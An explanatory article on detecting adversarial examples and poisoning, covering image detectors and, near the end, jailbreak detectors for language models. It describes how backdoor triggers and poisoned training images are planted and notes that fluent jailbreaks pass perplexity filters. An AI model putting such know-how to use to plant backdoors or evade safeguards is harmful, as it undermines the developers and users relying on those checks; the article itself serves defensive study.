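# Detecting adversarial examples at test time, and why detectors need clean reference data

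## What are adversarial examples, poisoned data and detectors?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. The best-known attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. The input is often an image, and people usually don't notice the change. One defence is a detector, which inspects each input to a model in use and rejects those that look manipulated. A detector needs something to compare inputs with, so its designers usually supply examples that they presume to be clean, meaning that no attacker has manipulated their content or labels. Attackers can also poison the data a model learns from by planting manipulated examples in it.

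### The classifier and the inputs that fool it

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is its answer. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) writes this function as $F_\Theta: \mathbb{R}^N \to \mathbb{R}^M$, where $N$ is the number of pixel values, $M$ is the number of classes and $\Theta$ is the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs, $N$ is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 and $M$ is 10.

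Between pixels and probabilities lie the inner layers. Each one multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad a_0 = x.$$

A feature vector is the list of numbers $a_i$ that an inner layer computes for an input. Researchers most often use the layer just before the output, because its numbers depend more on what the picture shows than on any single pixel. In InceptionV3, a widely used image network, that vector has 2,048 entries. Photographs of two different dogs may differ at nearly every pixel and still have feature vectors close together.

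Training picks $\Theta$ to minimise a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on a set of training images. The builders then check accuracy on separate validation images. Neither step tests how the network behaves on images designed to fool it.

Now write $C(x)$ for the class that the network assigns to $x$, and take a clean image $x$ that it classifies correctly. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ such that

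$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad C(x') \ne C(x).$$

The attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ must be small enough that the true class stays the same. An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer $t$ replaces the second condition with $C(x') = t$. The standard example, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a pair of panda pictures that look identical, but the network labels one as a panda and the other as something else.

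Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list the three usual ways to measure the distance $\|x' - x\|$. The $L_0$ distance is the number of changed pixels. The $L_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any pixel value. All three are imperfect measures of how similar two images look to a person.

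The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who searched in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a class they chose. They found that a network's answer can change within a small neighbourhood of an image, which they had not expected. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.

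Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation that needs only a linear model. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that such a model has 100,000 inputs and weights of average size 0.01. Shift every input by 0.007, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The output moves by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 7, although no single input has changed by more than 0.007. With random shifts the contributions mostly cancel. For a neural network, the attacker gets the right directions from the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the pixels:

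$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

What counts as a small change depends on the images. Goodfellow and his co-authors changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image network, with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. They allowed 0.25 on handwritten digits because those images are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after such a change.

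### Where each attack enters

The builders of a system with a detector collect and label data, train the model, calibrate the detector and deploy the two together. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks into only two stages, training and deployment. Calibration should be treated as a separate stage, because an attacker who can alter the calibration data can corrupt the detector without touching the model.

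| Attack | Where the attacker acts | Model altered? | Test input altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time evasion | Deployment | No | Yes |
| Backdoor poisoning | Data collection or training, then deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted poisoning | Data collection | Yes | No |
| Poisoning to lower accuracy overall | Data collection | Yes | No |

In test-time evasion, an attacker uses adversarial examples to exploit a weakness already present in an honestly trained model. ("Test time" and "inference time" both mean the period when a trained model is in use.) In poisoning, the attacker creates a weakness by manipulating the training data so that the model misbehaves.

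A backdoor is a behaviour planted in this way that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. To plant one, an attacker can add a small patch to some of the training images and change their labels to the class that the patch should produce, so that the network learns to associate the two. Gu and colleagues did this with a classifier of US traffic signs, using a yellow sticky note on a stop sign as one of the triggers. The backdoored network recognised the triggers reliably and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, so a customer who checked it on ordinary validation images would have noticed little wrong. The attacker in their study was the firm that the customer had hired to train the network, which could also alter the training procedure or set the parameters by hand. However the backdoor is planted, someone must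 still put the trigger into the input at test time. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data.

Some attackers cannot alter the test input. For example, a retailer who wants a competitor's emails marked as spam cannot edit those emails, but may be able to send mail to people inside an organisation whose filter learns from what they receive. This example comes from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which presents a targeted poisoning attack. Such an attack makes the model misclassify a particular input that nobody alters at test time.

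It works through the feature vector. The attacker picks a target image $t$, say of a fish, and a base image $b$ from another class, say of a dog, and computes a poison image

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta \|x - b\|_2^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature vector of $x$ and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. To a person $p$ looks like the dog, so an honest labeller labels it "dog". Its feature vector, however, lies next to that of the fish. When the builders train on it, the boundary between the classes shifts to put $p$ on the dog side, and the nearby fish tends to go with it. Shafahi and colleagues repeated the experiment for 1,099 target images, with one poison image each time, and succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

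That perfect record is partly due to the set-up. Only the last layer was trained, and it had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it was bound to fit the poison image exactly. When every layer was trained, on CIFAR-10, the attack took about 50 poison images and reached success rates of up to 60%.

Poisoning can also aim to make a model useless for everyone, which the taxonomy calls an availability attack. The attacker might, for instance, add training examples with wrong labels. In early attacks on spam filters, the attackers wrote spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail, and filters trained on it began to block legitimate mail. Routine measurements of accuracy reveal this kind of damage, but backdoors and targeted poisoning leave those measurements almost unchanged.

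### What a detector computes

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score $s(x)$ is a number meant to be high for manipulated inputs and low for clean ones, and the detector rejects $x$ whenever $s(x)$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Detectors differ mainly in the score. Many measure how unusual an input is compared with a set of examples presumed clean, called the reference data or, in some papers, the base set.

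Calibration means choosing $\tau$. A simple way is to score a batch of clean images and place the threshold so that only a tolerable share of them, perhaps 5%, exceeds it. Suppose that a detector calibrated like this then screens 1,000 clean images and 100 adversarial ones, with the following (invented) results:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
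| Clean images | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of attack inputs that the detector rejects, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly rejects, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. When attacks are rare, even a 5% false positive rate means that most rejected inputs are clean. If one input in a thousand is an attack, then out of a million inputs the detector rejects 800 attacks and 49,950 clean inputs, or about 62 false alarms for every attack caught.

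A true positive rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. When Carlini and Wagner tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10, a dataset the detectors' designers had made no claims about, they could reach a true positive rate of 70% only with a false positive rate of 40%.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a random attack input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. If three attack inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attack input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

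The AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it can mislead for the same reason. Suppose 10% of clean inputs score higher than every attack, and the rest score lower than every attack. This detector has a high AUROC of 0.9, but at a false positive rate of 5% it catches no attacks, because the threshold has to sit among the high-scoring clean inputs, above every attack. The AUROC also holds only for the attacks in the test, and an attacker can make different ones.

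### Why researchers turned to detection

For several years, researchers trying to defend against adversarial examples worked mostly on models that would classify them correctly. By 2017, most of the proposed defences had not worked as their designers hoped, and Carlini and Wagner judged that none could yet classify adversarial examples correctly.

One approach held up better than the rest. In adversarial training, the builders attack their own model throughout training and make it learn the right labels for the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as

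$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make and $L$ is the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the builder's. Under the strongest attacks that they tried, their model kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, at a time when the best ordinary classifiers reached about 95% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They took this as a sign that secure networks were within reach. It was real progress, but a classifier that is wrong more than half the time under attack is not one to rely on. The problem has not gone away since: Vassilev and colleagues still describe resistance to evasion without loss of accuracy as an open problem.

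Detection seemed to require less than correct classification. A detector only has to recognize that something is wrong with the altered picture and withhold the answer, without working out that the picture shows a panda. For some tasks, withholding the answer is the natural response anyway. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) points out that a system that decides whom to let into a building must be able to refuse.

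Researchers also had a reason to expect detection to work. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever finds. If clean images almost never fall in these pockets, comparing an input with clean images should reveal whether it is adversarial. Within about a year, seven papers proposed the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner later examined. The NIST taxonomy now reports that detection is as difficult as building a defence, though researchers had hoped it would be easier.

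A detector compares inputs with reference data that is presumed clean, so the whole approach depends on that data. In most experiments the researchers know the data is clean because they took a standard dataset and made the attacks themselves. Builders who gather images from the web or buy labels from a contractor have less assurance. In what Miller and colleagues call the embedded scenario, the training set may have been poisoned from the start, and no timestamps or records of origin identify a part of it that is certainly clean. If the builders draw their reference data from that set, the attacker's examples may help define what a normal input looks like. Detectors of adversarial examples are often said to be weaker against training-time poisoning than against test-time attacks, and contaminated reference data is one way this could be true.

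## How do detectors measure an input's distance from clean data?

A CIFAR-10 photograph is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value. Nearly every point in that space looks like television static. Researchers believe that real photographs fill only a thin, curved part of it, which they call the data manifold. A curled sheet of paper in a room is also a manifold, because the room has three dimensions but two numbers are enough to describe a position on the sheet.

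Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) based a detector on this idea in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Moving along the manifold can turn a photograph of one thing into a photograph of another. An adversarial change leaves the subject of the photograph the same. The researchers reasoned that it must therefore push the image off the manifold, so the image's distance from clean data should reveal the attack.

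The argument has a gap, because a change that leaves the subject as it was can also produce another ordinary photograph. Turning a dog's head slightly does this, and a network might still get the new photograph wrong. Feinman and colleagues acknowledged that they were relying on an assumption here. Three other groups soon built detectors on similar ideas, each with its own measure of distance from clean data. The four groups mostly tested against attackers who ignored the detector. Within months, Carlini and Wagner designed an attack against kernel density, the score that Feinman and colleagues had proposed, and made it far less effective.

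The same few attacks recur in these tests. Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps of the same kind, and the attacker can stop as soon as the network errs or continue well past that point. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats this until the image crosses it. The saliency map attack changes only the pixels that most raise the probability of the wrong class. The Carlini–Wagner attack, the strongest of the group at the time, uses numerical optimisation to search for a very small change that fools the network.

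### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

Feinman and colleagues measured distance between feature vectors from the last hidden layer, where they expected the manifold of each class to have a simpler shape. Write $\phi(x)$ for the feature vector of input $x$ in that layer, $t$ for the class that the network predicts and $X_t$ for the training images with label $t$. The density estimate is

$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

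A training image whose feature vector is close to that of $x$ adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds nearly 0. The estimate is therefore a soft count of neighbours, and a low count suggests that $x$ may be adversarial. The detector counts only neighbours from the predicted class. If an attacker makes the network classify a dog as a fish, the detector compares the dog's feature vector with those of real fish and should find few nearby.

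The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how close a training image must be to count as nearby. If it is too small, the density has a narrow spike at each training image, and clean inputs that fall between the spikes look abnormal. If it is too large, every input looks normal. The right value varies a great deal between datasets. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018), which compares this detector with its own, reports tuned bandwidths of 3.79 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

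Feinman and colleagues followed a few digits through the basic iterative method and computed the density at each step. The density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two curves usually crossed at about the point where the network changed its answer. The image therefore moves towards the wrong class, and the detector relies on it stopping short of that class's manifold. They conceded that density may fail when an adversarial example ends up right beside the manifold. For those cases they added a second score, based on how much the network's answer varies when they switch off random units.

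With the two scores combined, they reported AUROCs of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The test was fairly demanding because the detector also had to accept images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes, so a detector that reacted to any disturbance would have done badly.

Density alone gave much less consistent results across attacks. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Ma and colleagues, it reached 0.99 against the iterative attack that continues past the decision boundary, 0.68 against the version that stops as soon as it crosses, and 0.65 against the single gradient step. The size of the change doesn't explain this pattern. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Feinman and colleagues, the single step moved images further than the long iterative attack did (an average $L_2$ distance of 2.74 against 2.14), but it lowered the density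 of only 70% of them, compared with 99% for the iterative attack.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues thought density was the wrong thing to measure. They drew a normal point and an adversarial point, each with 50 neighbours within a fixed distance, an average distance of 0.19 to those neighbours and a kernel density of 0.92, so density scores cannot distinguish them. But the neighbours were arranged differently, and a measure of that arrangement gave 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

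Their measure comes from how volume grows. If you double the radius around a point, you take in twice as much of a line, four times as much of a flat surface and eight times as much of a solid. In $m$ dimensions the volume grows as $r^m$, so the growth rate reveals the dimension:

$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality applies this to data by counting data points in place of volume. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. The dimensionality at $x$ is the limit of $rF'(r)/F(r)$ as $r$ shrinks to zero. Nobody can compute that limit from a finite sample, so Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1(x) \le \dots \le r_k(x)$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

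$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

If an input's three nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms of 1/4, 2/4 and 4/4 are −1.386, −0.693 and 0. Their average is −0.693, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.693, or about 1.4. If the distances are 3, 3.5 and 4, the logarithms are −0.288, −0.134 and 0, which average −0.140, and the estimate is about 7.1. The second estimate is higher because all three neighbours lie near the outer edge of the ball that contains them. This is typical of high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume is close to its surface.

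The formula uses only the ratios between an input's distances to clean data, so the overall size of those distances doesn't affect the score. Distances of 10, 20 and 40 also give 1.4, which means an input can be far from all the clean data and still score low.

Adversarial examples should score high because most attacks can change every pixel. Clean images lie on a manifold of fairly low dimension, while the attacker uses all the dimensions of the surrounding space. The altered image lands just off the manifold, and its neighbours are likely to come from several classes, which together span more dimensions than any single class.

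To score an input, the detector compares it with the nearest 20 or 30 images in a random batch of 100 normal training images. It repeats this at every layer, including pooling and other intermediate steps, which gave 26 numbers per image for the 12-layer network in the CIFAR-10 tests. A logistic regression then combines these numbers into one score. The builders train it to separate adversarial examples they make themselves from normal and noisy images. Ma and colleagues assume, as earlier work did, that the original training set contains no adversarial examples.

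The detector reached AUROCs of 0.992 on MNIST, 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on SVHN against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Combining density and dropout uncertainty gave 0.954, 0.938 and 0.907. On CIFAR-10, the detector was weaker against the single-step gradient attack (0.82) and the iterative attack that stops as soon as it succeeds (0.83). A detector trained only on single-step attacks also detected the other attacks, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.93, which suggests that different attacks leave similar traces.

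Ma and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and ran the attacks at their default settings. Two months later, in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) varied how confidently the adversarial examples fooled the network and also made examples on a network other than the one under attack. They reported limitations in both cases, and found the score ineffective for examples made on another network.

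### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, although clean feature vectors may vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each direction in units of its usual variation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of what became the standard detector of this type. From the $N$ training images they compute a mean feature vector for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix shared by all classes:

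$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\!\top}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector and $N_c$ the number of training images in class $c$. An input's score is its squared distance to the closest class mean:

$$s(x) = \min_c \big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\!\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big).$$

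(Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front and call the result a confidence score.)

Suppose a class of clean data follows a two-dimensional normal distribution with its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 1 horizontally and 0.04 vertically, and no correlation between the two directions. A threshold of 5.99 then gives a false positive rate of 5%. The point (2, 0) scores 2²/1 = 4 and passes. The point (0, 1) is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it scores 1²/0.04 = 25 and the detector rejects it. Clean data varies little in the vertical direction, where the standard deviation is 0.2, so this point is five standard deviations from the mean.

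Why not just look at how confident the classifier is? The last step of most classifiers is a softmax, which turns a set of class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Lee and colleagues start from a textbook fact: if the feature vectors in each class follow a normal distribution and all classes share one covariance matrix, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. The log density of class $c$ is, up to a constant,

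$$-\tfrac12 f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f + \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

The term $-\tfrac12 f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when one computes the probability of one class relative to the others. The input's squared distances to the classes therefore affect these probabilities only through their differences. If the squared distances to two equally common classes are 1,000 and 1,100, the odds in favour of the nearer class are $e^{50}$ to 1. The softmax gives that class a probability of almost 1, even though the input is far from both. The Mahalanobis score reveals this because it measures the squared distance to the nearer class, 1,000, directly.

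Normally distributed features lead to a softmax, but a softmax classifier can also have features with quite different distributions. Lee and colleagues say only that their features "might" be normally distributed. As support, they classified images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the accuracy of the softmax. This shows that the means and the covariance separate the classes well, but it is weaker evidence about the outer edges of the distributions, where a detector has to place its threshold.

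The full detector computes a score at many layers and adds the scores up, using weights from a logistic regression, because earlier layers often separated abnormal inputs better than the last one did. Before scoring, it also shifts the input slightly in the direction that makes it look more normal, which in experiments could widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs.

The table gives the AUROCs that Lee and colleagues reported for three detectors on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer network. Each detector was trained on the attack it was tested on.

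| Score | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with classifier confidence | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |

They then trained the detectors on fast gradient sign examples alone. The Mahalanobis detector still reached 0.989 against the basic iterative method and 0.939 against Carlini–Wagner, but it fell to 0.781 against DeepFool. The density detector dropped to 0.162 against the basic iterative method, far below chance, so it usually rated attack images as cleaner than clean ones.

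The dimensionality score reaches 0.822 against Carlini–Wagner in this table, but Ma and colleagues had reported 0.989 on the same dataset six months earlier. They used a 12-layer network, and the two groups set up their attacks and tests separately. Whatever the exact cause, a detector's AUROC evidently doesn't carry over from one network to the next. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a detector for vision sensors, similarly states that the dimensionality and Mahalanobis scores do well in controlled settings but often deteriorate on deeper networks and more complex images.

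The means and the covariance are averages over the reference data, so manipulated examples in that data can distort them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, replace them with estimates that resist outliers.

### Reconstruction error of an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. One half, the encoder, turns the image into an internal representation, and the other half, the decoder, turns that back into an image. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, train one on normal images only and use its error on an input $x$ as the score:

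$$E(x) = \|x - \mathrm{ae}(x)\|_p.$$

The autoencoder is trained only on normal images, so it should reconstruct those well and anything off the manifold badly. With a large $p$, the $p$-norm of the reconstruction error depends mostly on the pixel with the largest error, while a small $p$ gives more weight to errors across the whole image. On MNIST, Meng and Chen used two detectors, one with $p = 1$ and one with $p = 2$.

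They trained the MNIST autoencoders on 55,000 images and set each threshold on 5,000 others, so that the detector wrongly rejected at most 0.1% of those 5,000. They needed no attack examples at any stage, which they saw as the main advantage over detectors trained on attacks, since those may fail on attacks absent from their training data. The autoencoder also needs no class labels or access to the classifier's inner layers.

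Small adversarial changes can produce only a small reconstruction error. Meng and Chen therefore added a second check for CIFAR-10, which runs the classifier on both $x$ and $\mathrm{ae}(x)$ and compares the two sets of probabilities, which should be nearly equal for a clean image. The last component, the reformer, passes every accepted image through an autoencoder before classification to try to move slightly altered images back towards the manifold.

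The whole system handled more than 99% of adversarial images correctly in nine of ten attack settings on MNIST, and between 76% and 100% on CIFAR-10. An image counts as a success if the detector rejects it or if the classifier gets it right after reforming, so these figures are not detection rates. Some of the attacks were also very weak. With the weakest one on MNIST, the unprotected classifier was still right 96.8% of the time. The Carlini–Wagner results are more informative because those attacks always fooled the unprotected classifier. The system handled 92% to 99.8% of those images correctly on MNIST, depending on the distance measure, and 77.5% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%, a loss of about four correct answers per hundred images, though Meng and Chen call this reduction small.

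In tests that varied how confidently the attack images fooled the classifier, the detector caught the high-confidence images, which lie far from the manifold, and the reformer repaired the low-confidence ones. Both were less effective at intermediate confidence, but the defense's success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed above 80% even there.

The four detectors need rather different things from their builders:

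| Score | What the detector compares an input with | Class labels? | Attack examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Training images of the predicted class | Yes | Only when combined with another score |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | A random batch of normal training images, at each layer | No | Yes, to weight the layers |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means and shared covariance of the training images, at each layer | Yes | Yes, to weight the layers |
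| Reconstruction error | What an autoencoder learned from normal images | No | No |

### The same scores in recent image work

Researchers still use the Mahalanobis and dimensionality scores, mostly as baselines for new methods. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes the Mahalanobis detector in its comparisons and computes the class distributions from clean training data, as in 2018. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) compares its own detector with both scores on CIFAR-10 and criticizes both for still needing adversarial examples for training. Its detector uses only statistics of clean images and reached an accuracy above 80% across several attacks.

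*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the Mahalanobis detector on radiological images with a method that adds random noise and checks whether the prediction changes. The Mahalanobis detector performed well against typical attacks, but it was less accurate than the noise method on all three networks and raised more false alarms. Such comparisons call for some caution, because the people who run the baseline are usually presenting a method of their own. Here, they used three layers for the detector on two of the networks and only one on the third, where more would have required too much computation, whereas Lee and colleagues took a score from the end of every block of layers.

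*GradID* (2025) also uses intrinsic dimensionality, but measures it on gradients, which attackers use to work out how to change an input. Its detector first compresses the gradients, to ten dimensions for CIFAR-10. With an 18-layer network, it detected every CIFAR-10 example from three of the attacks and at least 92.7% from each of the others. On 4,952 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, which are larger and more complicated, its detection rate was at least 85.4%. These are detection rates at particular thresholds, so they can't be compared with the AUROCs from 2018.

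### Improbable text and unusual activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most detectors for such models look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get an answthat the developers trained the model to refuse. Like adversarial examples, jailbreaks attack a trained model at test time, but the attacker has no original input to stay close to and can write any prompt that works.

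Some jailbreaks come from automated searches that add strings of characters to a request, and the results often read as gibberish. A perplexity filter catches text of this sort by asking how improbable a language model finds it. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

The perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, and 1,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1/1,000. The filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. The reference data is less visible than in the image detectors because it includes all the text the language model was trained on.

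An average over a long prompt can hide a short burst of nonsense. If 180 tokens of probability 1/10 are followed by 20 tokens of probability 1/1,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 16. A window covering just the last 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 1,000. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes two filters that Jain and others presented in 2023, a simple one that scores the entire prompt and a windowed one that scores it in chunks.

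The threshold again depends on clean examples. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets it as low as possible without rejecting any of the study's original prompts. The false positive rate is therefore zero on those prompts, but it may be higher on other kinds of legitimate text, such as computer code or a language the model knows poorly.

Fluent attacks get past the perplexity filter. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one on 3,000 records of jailbreaks written in ordinary language. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 were successful jailbreaks. A separate rule in the same defence, based on a ratio of tokens, stopped 803 records, none of which had a suspicious perplexity. The paper attributes the failure to the way people deploy the filter, since it works against the gibberish it was meant for and its designers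 had warned that it fails on prompts written by people. This seems fair, but someone who runs a public chatbot can't choose which kind of attack it will face.

Other detectors use the model's activations, which correspond to an image network's feature vectors. *TrajGuard* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance in nearly the same way as Lee and colleagues. It measures how far the activations at selected layers lie from those of benign prompts, and repeats the measurement as the model writes its answer, so it can detect a jailbreak that looks harmless at first. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that activations separate jailbreaks from benign prompts across several families of models. In one of these, Mamba, whose design differs from that of most language models, the separation appeared in early layers and grew with depth.

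*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector that compares a new prompt with a set of benign and malicious reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records the position of the nearest benign one. A position of 15, for example, means that fourteen malicious prompts are closer. Jailbreaks tended to be nearer to malicious prompts in the early layers and nearer to benign ones in the deeper layers, so a detector that used only a deep layer could mistake a jailbreak for clean data. This detector instead records the positions at all layers and flags any prompt whose sequence of positions differs from those typical of benign prompts.

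## How do detectors use unstable predictions or learn from attack examples?

The detectors described so far measure how far an input lies from clean data. Others slightly disturb the input or the network and check whether the prediction changes. The network should still label a clean photograph of a dog as a dog, but its prediction for an adversarial image may well change. Some designers instead generate attacks themselves and train a classifier to recognise them, without assuming what distinguishes an attack from a clean input.

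### Predictions near a decision boundary

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a network is undecided between two classes. The stability tests assume that adversarial examples lie close to a decision boundary. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* that they should, because an attacker who wants the smallest change that works will stop just after crossing the boundary.

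Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a clean image lies 3 units from the nearest boundary and an adversarial example lies 0.1 units beyond it. Random noise then moves each one towards or away from the boundary with a standard deviation of 0.5 units. The clean image changes class only if the noise moves it more than six standard deviations towards the boundary, which practically never happens. The adversarial example crosses back if the noise moves it more than 0.2 standard deviations, which happens about 42% of the time.

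But this assumption depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who can make a larger change may push the image 3 units past the boundary, where its prediction is as stable as the clean image's. Jin and colleagues also describe inputs with a backdoor trigger as being far from the boundary, so a test for unstable predictions would miss them.

### Feature squeezing

An image contains far more detail than a classifier needs, and attackers can use the excess to construct adversarial examples. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) therefore removes some of the detail and compares the network's predictions before and after.

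One of their squeezers reduces the number of values a pixel can take. With one bit per pixel, values below 0.5 become 0 and the rest become 1, so if an attacker raises a black background pixel from 0 to 0.25, the squeezer returns it to 0. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If eight pixels in a 3 × 3 block are at about 0.2 and the attacker has set the ninth to 0.9, the median is still about 0.2.

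Write $f(x)$ for the list of class probabilities and $q_k$ for the squeezers. The score is the largest total change in the probabilities that any squeezer causes:

$$s(x) = \max_k \|f(x) - f(q_k(x))\|_1.$$

If squeezing changes a two-class network's probabilities for a clean input from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.88, 0.12), the score is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. If it changes an adversarial input's probabilities from (0.85, 0.15) to (0.20, 0.80), the score is 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30. The highest possible score is 2. Any threshold between 0.04 and 1.30 separates these two inputs.

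The maximum matters because a squeezer may undo one attack and leave another intact. Rounding works better against small changes spread over the whole image, while the median works better against large changes to a few pixels. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, therefore recommends using several squeezers together.

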